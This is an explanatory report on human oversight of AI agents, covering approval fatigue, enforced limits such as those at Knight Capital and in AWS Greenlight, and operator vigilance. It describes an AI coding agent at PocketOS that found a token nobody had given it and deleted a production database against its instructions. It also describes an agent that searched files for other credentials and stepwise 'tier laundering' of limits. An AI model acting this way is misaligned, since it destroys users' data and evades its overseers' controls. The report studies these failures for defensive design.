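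A controlled test gives stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a second AI model that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

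The testers were not working on their own projects, so they were probably less careful than a developer with a live database would be. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts with the classifier for most customers. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

The counts also allow a calculation that Anthropic does not make. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If the company had kept both checks, the combined catch rate would have been

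(937 + 6) / 1,053 = 0.896, or 89.6%,

compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A tired human approver behind an automatic filter adds almost nothing. That doesn't make the filter sufficient. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17%. Most of the misses it examined involved consent. The classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

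Fatigue isn't the only cause of bad approvals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action saw only 18 prompts but approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions. Some may have liked the extra actions, and others may not have noticed that they were extra.

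A second group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Although they made these choices calmly beforehand, they let through about 60% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved more than the first group did. A standing rule protects people only if it settles the decision in advance, so a company that sorts its agent's actions and puts nearly everything under "one approver" has made the same mistake.

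The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents wrote for open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Written comments on the code fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last. The size of the submissions stayed about the same, and approval of code written by humans in the same projects declined. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the period, so some of the increase in approvals may reflect better code.

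People may not notice when they start checking less carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 12 people interviewed about their everyday AI use could describe reduced oversight in general but might not recognise it as it happened. Asking approvers whether they still read the requests is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues turn such findings into a broader argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. It runs roughly as follows.

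1. Reliable oversight takes attention, knowledge of the task and a current picture of what the system is doing.
2. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves.
3. An agent takes over the work and leaves the person a stream of requests that arrive faster than anyone can examine them.
4. The person therefore gets worse at oversight by doing it, and is least prepared for the rare case that matters most.
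5. Developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour agents whose plans are easy to skim.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the fourth step in 1983 and called it an irony of automation. Studies of automation in several fields support it. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is consistent with it, but shows attention fading within hours rather than skill fading over years. The fifth step is a plausible risk, but Mitchell and colleagues have no direct evidence for it. Their paper is a position paper with no new experiments, and some of the research it cites is early, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI help.

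Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can form habits. They partly accept that better tools would help, but argue that no interface can remove the tiredness of someone who has approved requests for six hours.

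The remedies from Mitchell and colleagues include breaks, rotation between people, regular practice at the task without AI, and planted errors that reveal whether the approver is still reading. One advantage of these remedies is that they don't depend on how alert the approver feels. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how carefully employees review is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data against them. They also acknowledge that employees who know the measure may learn to satisfy it, for example by leaving a request open for a minute before clicking.

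### Where review helped

Human review does not always fail. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. In one condition, people checked only the finished result. In the other, the agent paused for checks at a few intermediate points. A model chose these points by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work when a mistake is found late. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the intermediate checks, and 81% of the participants preferred them.

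*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports an experiment on deceptive website designs. People overseeing an agent avoided some traps, often without identifying them, by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. As a result, some tasks were abandoned. The overseers also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions, which appeared on different parts of the screen.

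The largest success comes from medicine. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2023, an AI system scored the mammograms of about 40,000 women for risk. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. A similar number of women had the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard screening, and reduced the number of readings by 44%.

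The reviewers in these studies had far fewer decisions to make, or focused on where an error was most likely. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants saw a meaningful piece of work at each pause instead of a single command. The agents also made mistakes often enough to keep participants checking, whereas someone who has seen 200 safe commands in a row has learned to expect another. When participants objected to something, they could correct the agent and let it continue. Plans in Claude Code share most of these features, which may be why users reject them so much more often than single commands.

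These successes also have limits. Zhou and colleagues measured speed and preference in tasks where the right answer was known, which is very different from catching one dangerous action in a thousand. The radiologists in the Swedish trial examined the original images, so they didn't have to rely on the AI's score alone.

### A thousand calls a day

A tool call is a single use of a software tool by an agent, such as opening a file or sending a message. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 of them a day and a person takes 30 seconds to review each. Full review would take

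1,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds, or 8.3 hours,

which is more than a full working day with no breaks. Much of the work may not need it. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent at Amazon that investigates alarms from the company's Kiro coding service. Of its tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and it uses read-only credentials for the cloud accounts it examines. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis within 14 minutes, and the engineer on call decided what to do about it.

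If the same share held for the 1,000 calls, 31 would do something other than read. Reviewing those would take

31 × 30 seconds = 930 seconds, or about 16 minutes.

The approver could even spend five minutes on each of the 31 requests and finish in about two and a half hours. Anthropic's testers had almost stopped refusing requests after 50, and 31 is below that number. But an agent that investigates alarms mostly reads. One that writes code or answers customers would make many more calls that need approval, so a company needs to count those calls for its own agents.

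This arrangement is weak because it treats reading as harmless. Yan points out that looking at a bank record is only a read, but the information is sensitive. An agent can also read a password and then use it. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Each search was a read, so an approval requirement for writes would not have applied until the agent logged in with someone else's key. Some reads also send data out, because an agent that opens a web page can put a secret in the address it requests.

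Steps that are harmless on their own can also add up to a harmful result, which Bahidika calls tier laundering. Suppose the factory lets its agent adjust a voltage limit by up to 0.1 volts without approval. The agent raises the limit from 5.25 to 5.34, then to 5.43, then to 5.52. No step breaks the rule, but the bench is back at the setting that let 200 faulty power supplies through. An approver who sees requests one at a time would also have trouble noticing the total change.

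Classifying actions by their cumulative effect solves the simpler cases. The factory should measure every change against the specification, not the previous setting. It should also base approval requirements on what the agent has already done, so that sending a message normally needs no approval but does once the agent has opened customer records. Longer or more varied sequences are harder because nobody can list them all in advance. A person who reviews the day's actions together has some chance of seeing the pattern, but only after the agent has acted.

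### Relaxing approval as the record grows

A company that has approved an agent's requests for months without finding a fault will want to review fewer of them. An international consensus on AI safety priorities, drawn up after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, supports this in principle. It calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, and it allows developers and deployers to relax approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates reliability.

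Experienced users let Claude Code proceed automatically more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). This may be sensible if they have learned where problems tend to start, or they may have tired of approving actions and step in occasionally when something alarms them. The usage data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

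The main objection is that a good record on routine actions says little about rare ones. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 actions without a fault. If those actions are a fair sample of its future work, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 will go wrong. But suppose only ten of them were deletions. Ten successes are compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a failure rate for deletions as high as

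1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26, or 26%.

To be confident that fewer than 1% of deletions go wrong, the company would need about 300 deletions in a row without a fault. An agent that deletes something once a week would take almost six years to make that many.

A company should therefore relax approval for one class of action at a time and count only actions in that class towards its track record. It can test rare and severe actions in a realistic copy of the system, or keep requiring approval for them. Someone must also have checked the results, because a year of approvals that nobody read shows only that nobody objected. The record applies only to a particular version of the model with particular tools, so each new version needs a new record, as the UK AI Security Institute learned from giving newer models open internet access.

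## Limiting what a system can do without approval

An approval gate is useful only if the action can wait for a person. In August 2012, a trading system at Knight Capital, a US broker, made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. People can't approve actions one by one at that speed. They have to set a limit beforehand on how much the system may do, and a separate mechanism has to enforce it, because the system can exceed the limit before anyone notices.

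A simple formula gives the amount at risk when a system goes wrong:

exposure = rate of loss × time until it stops.

Attentive staff can shorten the time, but rarely to less than a few minutes. An enforced limit caps the loss however long they take.

### The eighth server at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

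The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme on 1 August for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code for it. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and never tested whether the function still worked without it.

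Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. The router traded 397 million shares in response to 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

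Starting at about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account for unmatched trades, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

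Technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven good servers, which began running Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect.

The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted position totaled $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $2.46 million a second, and Knight lost about 7% of that amount. These averages give a rough idea of how much other arrangements would have saved.

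| What stops the router | Time until it stops | Unwanted position | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, as happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| Staff who disconnect it first and investigate later | 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| A cap of $100 million that blocks orders | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| The existing $2 million limit, if it had blocked orders | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |

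The real rate varied, and the failed repair probably raised it. The $2 million limit might have blocked legitimate trades on an ordinary day, but even a cap fifty times as high would have avoided more than 98% of the loss. Knight knew how to build such a cap, because one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies. Knight paid the SEC $12 million in the first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5.

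### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that an AI agent had deleted the live production database that the company's customers relied on. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

A summary on bubbles.town describes the incident. The agent had a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. When its credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed deleting production volumes. Railway's service didn't require confirmation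 and kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so a single request deleted both in nine seconds.

Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine, a technology news site, reports that the latest remaining restore point was months old and that the company could not fully recover later data. An article on the legal site Mondaq and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* both report that the data was eventually recovered, according to Mondaq after an outage of more than 30 hours. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a weaker source, adds that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but that full reconstruction would take weeks. Techzine may have described the situation before Railway's recovery. Railway probably restored most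 of the database, but none of these accounts gives a count of the records.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". According to Particle's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, Railway said it had recovered the data and patched its service to delay deletions. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* blames PocketOS for letting the agent work with production-level access. The Mondaq article blames people and infrastructure rather than the AI, citing the token's unrestricted permissions, the missing confirmation, the backups stored with the data, and the lack of an approval gate.

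Holding each party accountable for what it could have changed would settle much of this dispute. Only Railway could restrict its tokens or delay a deletion on its servers. PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent and stored a recent backup elsewhere. The Verge reports that PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed such access, which puts more of the blame for the token on Railway but doesn't excuse the missing backup. Cursor and Anthropic have to explain why an agent searched for a token that nobody had given it.

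The exposure formula needs adjusting here because the loss had no steady rate. One request did all the damage in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene. The relevant time is how long it took to restore service, which was about 30 hours, or 12,000 times as long as the deletion.

A cap on the number of deletions would have helped only if PocketOS had set it to zero. If Railway had waited 48 hours before erasing anything, staff could have cancelled the request. If they had needed an hour to notice and another to reconnect the volume, the outage would have lasted two hours. A daily backup with another provider, under credentials the agent couldn't reach, would have put at most a day's bookings at risk instead of several months', though it would not have prevented the outage.

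### Why an instruction is not an enforced limit

The agent's instructions forbade destructive actions. Particle reports that when Crane asked the agent for an explanation, its reply said that it had broken explicit rules and guessed instead of checking. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A model generates such an explanation after the event, so the explanation may not describe what caused the action. The deleted volume is enough to show that the instructions did not prevent a destructive action.

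An instruction is text that the model reads along with its task, the files it opens and the error messages it receives. It makes some actions less likely, but if the model still produces a forbidden command, the command runs. An enforced limit is a check in another program, such as the service that receives the request, which blocks the action regardless of the model's reasoning. A company can test whether a limit is enforced by having someone use the agent's credentials to attempt the forbidden action on a safe copy of the system. If the attempt succeeds, the limit is only an instruction.

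Even a very obedient agent will eventually break a rule that nothing enforces. Suppose it follows an instruction on 99.9% of the occasions when the instruction applies. The chance that it does so on all of 1,000 occasions is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37, or 37%.

*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, uses nearly the same calculation for errors in general and gets about 35%. That estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, because an agent can often notice and correct them. It is fairer for deletions, where one failure may be enough to cause the loss.

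Companies should still write instructions, since some limits, such as "don't promise customers more than we can deliver", are too vague for a program to check. But if breaking a rule could destroy the business, the company needs to enforce it outside the model.

### Who sets each limit

A limit is effective only if unauthorized people can't change it. The table shows one possible arrangement for a company that runs trading software or AI agents.

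| Control | Who sets it | Who may change it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Owner of the data or system | The owner, with an expiry date on any extra permission | Try forbidden actions with every credential the agent can reach |
| Separate test and production credentials | Team that runs production | The same team; developers can't issue themselves production keys | Use a test key on production; search test machines for production keys |
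| Pre-trade limits | Risk staff outside the trading desk | Two risk staff together, for a stated period | Send oversized and duplicate orders to a simulated exchange |
| Staged release | Engineer in charge of the release | A second engineer approves each larger stage | Compare the version on every server; rehearse going back |
| Delayed deletion | The storage provider sets a minimum; the customer may lengthen it | Nobody can shorten it for a deletion already pending | Delete a dummy database, check who receives the notice, restore it |
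| Emergency stop | Head of operations | Anyone on duty may use it; two named people approve a restart | Timed drills while the system is busy |

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task requires. Railway gave every token full permissions, according to the Mondaq article, so PocketOS could not have created one with fewer. A customer in that position can put a small program between the agent and the provider. The program holds the token and passes on only requests to change domains.

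PocketOS had a separate test environment, and the agent's first credentials failed there. The separation failed because the agent could read a file containing a production key. An agent's permissions therefore include those of every key it can find. Test data also needs to be kept separate from live data. In October 2011, after a weekend test, a Knight trading desk kept using test data to produce live price quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

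SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market. The controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, or that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. The broker chooses the thresholds, but where the check happens matters just as much. Knight screened orders before they reached its router, so its controls missed the faulty orders that the router itself created. For an AI agent, the equivalent is an hourly cap on refunds, messages or changed records, applied at the last point before they leave the company. The cap should also include requests still in progress, because Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders.

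The earlier stages of Knight's release could not have revealed the fault, because the new type of order did not arrive until 1 August. In a useful staged release, one server takes the new orders while engineers compare its inputs with its outputs, and the other servers join one at a time. The fault would then have appeared when the eighth server joined, and the engineers would have known which change to undo. Engineers also need to test returning to the old code, since doing so made things worse at Knight. A company can release a new version of an agent in the same way by giving it a small share of the work first.

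A delay before deletion helps only if someone learns that a deletion is pending. If the database keeps running until the delay expires, the customer may not notice anything until the data is gone. The provider should disconnect the database immediately but keep the data, so that the outage alerts the customer. The factory with the test bench could use a similar delay by holding each day's power supplies until the next morning's reference check has passed. If a voltage limit was wrong, the factory would then spend a day retesting instead of having to issue a recall.

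An emergency stop should cut off an agent's access, because an agent that has misread its task may also misread an instruction to stop. The company can revoke the agent's credentials or close its network connection. Some stops should also be automatic. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's reading of the SEC order, lists controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. At Knight, a program that compared filled orders with the customers' original orders could have stopped the system within seconds.

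### What AWS announced in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 AWS announced AWS IAM for Agents, which will give every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity. Many agents currently use an employee's credentials. According to HeadTopics' *AWS, AI 에이전트 통제 기술 '트러스트 인 디스' 공개*, this gives them more access than they need and makes it hard to tell whether the person or the agent acted.

KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) found no price or general release date for AWS's new agent identities, and no explanation of how they will relate to existing permissions. It also notes that an agent with a broad role can still do everything that role allows, whatever its identity. Companies can already give each agent a distinct identity with an earlier AWS service, AgentCore Identity.

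AWS Greenlight is further along and is available to customers as a preview. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight blocks an agent from using any tool or reaching any network destination until a team allows it. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures and the agent's past activity. Automated reasoning, which uses logic to establish whether a statement follows from a set of rules, then checks for conflicts between rules and for unintended routes to a resource. Before approving a rule, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. A gateway or sandbox outside the agent enforces the approved rules, so the agent can't change them.

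AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced enforcement outside the agent a year before Greenlight, though those policy controls were still in preview in January 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Greenlight adds the logical check of the rules themselves.

*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS's claims that this method of checking can prove or disprove things with 100% certainty and that companies will have to test each rule only once. Shawn Bice, an AWS vice president, says more narrowly that the method covers all combinations of actions within a specified model, according to UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*. That qualification matters because the model may be wrong. If PocketOS had described its token as one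 that could only change domains, a proof based on that description would have been logically valid but would not have saved the database.

Greenlight might still have blocked the deletion if the agent had run inside the sandbox and Railway had not been on the list of permitted destinations. An agent running on a developer's own computer with an open connection could have bypassed Greenlight. Support for several agents working together is planned but not yet available. Delta Air Lines and the other companies that AWS names are still planning or considering using Greenlight, so their interest is not yet evidence that it works.

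AWS also announced Bedrock Gateway, which can block requests to AI models once a user or group has spent its budget. It is open only to selected customers so far. It limits the cost of running agents but not the harm they can do, since the request that deleted PocketOS's database would have fitted into almost any budget.

### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

Wheatley reports that many users think human review defeats the purpose of automation, because agents keep waiting for people. This objection applies much less to limits, which interrupt only the actions that exceed them, than to approvals, which interrupt every action they cover. Still, an agent that can do very little saves very little work. PocketOS's agent could have worked on its staging task all day without permission to delete anything in production. A limit can even give an agent more freedom, because a company that knows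 the worst possible loss has less reason to approve each step.

Limits sometimes stop legitimate work. Suppose a broker of Knight's size sets its cap so low that the cap mistakenly halts trading once a month, costing $50,000 each time. These mistakes cost $600,000 a year, so a loss of $460 million equals about 770 years of them. The cap is worth having if the yearly chance of a loss on that scale is greater than one in 770. The same calculation could easily favour removing a limit that protects only against small, reversible errors.

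The delays caused by limits are hardest to avoid when nobody can predict what an agent will need. An agent that repairs unfamiliar faults at night may need access to a system that no one thought to list. The on-call engineer can issue a one-hour credential for that system, but the fault remains until the engineer responds. If this happens often, employees will be tempted to give the agent their own login, which removes the limits and hides who acted. The owner of each system should therefore review refused requests every week and widen any permissions that proved too narrow.

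## Supervising systems while they run

Limits cap the damage a system can do, but somebody still has to notice when it goes wrong within those limits. That job usually goes to an operator who watches the system run and steps in if necessary. Research since the 1940s suggests that people do this job badly even when they try hard.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automating a process can make the operator's job harder. It draws mainly on control rooms in process industries, such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

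She argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Taking over requires skill, knowledge and an up-to-date picture of the process, and automation weakens all three. A practised operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, but one who has spent years watching tends to overshoot and correct, and can't easily tell whether the fault or the corrections are making the plant swing. Knowledge fades too, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must suddenly take over from a computer has no time to do so. The takeover also demands more skill than ordinary operation did,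 because something has probably gone wrong in an unusual way.

A person watching an automated system can miss a fault because the controller compensates for it until it no longer can. If a company installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people do, nobody can check those decisions in real time. Bainbridge adds that making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

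The paper's argument relies on other people's studies, some of which provide evidence against it. In one, pilots reported planning more during an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was on, apparently because it freed them to think. The argument is strongest where faults are rare and taking over the work requires skill. An operator who only has to press a stop button needs much less practice, but still has to notice that something is wrong.

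### How long people can watch

Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She cites the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force because radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one each second. It made a double step twelve times every half-hour, and they had to press a key each time. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth.

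People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for a tool in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Supervisors' other work also competes for their attention. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to perform two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when its reliability stayed constant, apparently because they had learned to stop checking it.

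These were simple laboratory tasks with nothing at stake, so the percentages don't transfer directly to a control room. But an AI agent's supervisor could easily face worse conditions. Mackworth's volunteers saw 24 signals an hour, while someone supervising a good AI agent might wait weeks for a serious error.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

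| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as "other", vehicle or bicycle; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency; holds back braking for one second without an alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
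| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer; the car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and so couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. If full automated braking couldn't prevent a crash after that second, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

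The NTSB calculated that a driver had to brake fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time, so an alert at 1.2 seconds would have come too late. An alert at 3.8 seconds, when the classification began to alternate, would have left almost two seconds to react. But an experimental system's classifications are often uncertain, and frequent alerts of that kind might have taught operators to ignore them.

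The car's operator spent 34% of her driving time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction near the time of the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car (Fortune, 2019). Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors,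 Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. It had no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash, and it had given her a performance award a few months earlier. The division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

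The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The agency does not assign blame, so the criminal courts handled that separately. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She was the only person charged. Her lawyers maintained that she had been listening to the show, not watching it. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

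This comes close to a moral crumple zone, but Vasquez had a working brake and had broken a rule she knew, and she should answer for that. The managers who removed her colleague and the backup braking should also have had to answer for relying on one person's unbroken attention, but the criminal case did not require them to.

### How many alarms one person can handle

In July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. British investigators found that the flood of alarms had made it harder to see what was wrong.

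The process industries now have two widely used guides to how many alarms an operator can handle. EEMUA 191, from a British association of industrial equipment users, treats a long-term average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes as manageable, and one every two minutes as likely to be too demanding. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, similarly treats about six alarms an hour as acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. An alarm flood begins when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Plants should spend less than 1% of their time in a flood.

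These are rules of thumb for process plants, and nobody has established that they fit AI agents. An operator can deal with some alarms in seconds, but answering an agent's question may require reading several files. Most questions can also wait a little longer than rising pressure in a tank. Whether or not the rules fit, the standard's definition of an alarm is useful. An alarm signals that something needs a timely response, so a message that an agent has finished a task belongs in a log.

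### Twenty agents and one supervisor

Suppose the factory expands to 20 test benches, each run by its own AI agent, and one shift operator supervises them all. Each agent raises an average of 1.5 questions an hour, and each answer takes two minutes. The work comes to

20 × 1.5 × 2 minutes = 60 minutes an hour.

The operator has no time left for a break or for checking agents that haven't asked a question. Thirty questions an hour is five times the acceptable rate in the alarm guidance. Four agents would keep the operator within the acceptable rate, and eight would reach the maximum manageable rate under ISA-18.2.

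Queues form long before the hour is full, because questions arrive at irregular times and some take longer than others. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on a question:

wait = average answer time × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the hour that the operator spends answering. It assumes that questions arrive at random, that answer times vary widely around two minutes, and that agents continue with other work while they wait.

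| Agents | Questions an hour | Share of the hour spent answering | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 20% | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 16 | 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 18 | 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 19 | 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes |
| 20 | 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Increasing the number of agents from 18 to 20 turns an 18-minute wait into a queue that never clears. If each agent stops working while it waits, the queue can't grow forever, because a stopped agent sends no new requests, but about three of the 20 agents are then idle at any time.

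Two minutes is also optimistic. If the operator needs another minute to recall what each agent was doing, questions from 13 agents nearly fill the hour. Questions may also arrive together. If the shared file of voltage limits becomes unavailable, all 20 agents may ask about it within a minute, which is a flood by the refinery definition. The factory should combine such questions into one.

The long, uneventful watch that Mackworth studied is less of a problem here because the operator is busy. But the operator may check only the agents that request help. An agent that has misread its instructions with high confidence won't request any, so nobody checks it.

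### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed data on this come from a developer, Anthropic, whose *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including Claude Code sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's start and its next stop), while more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

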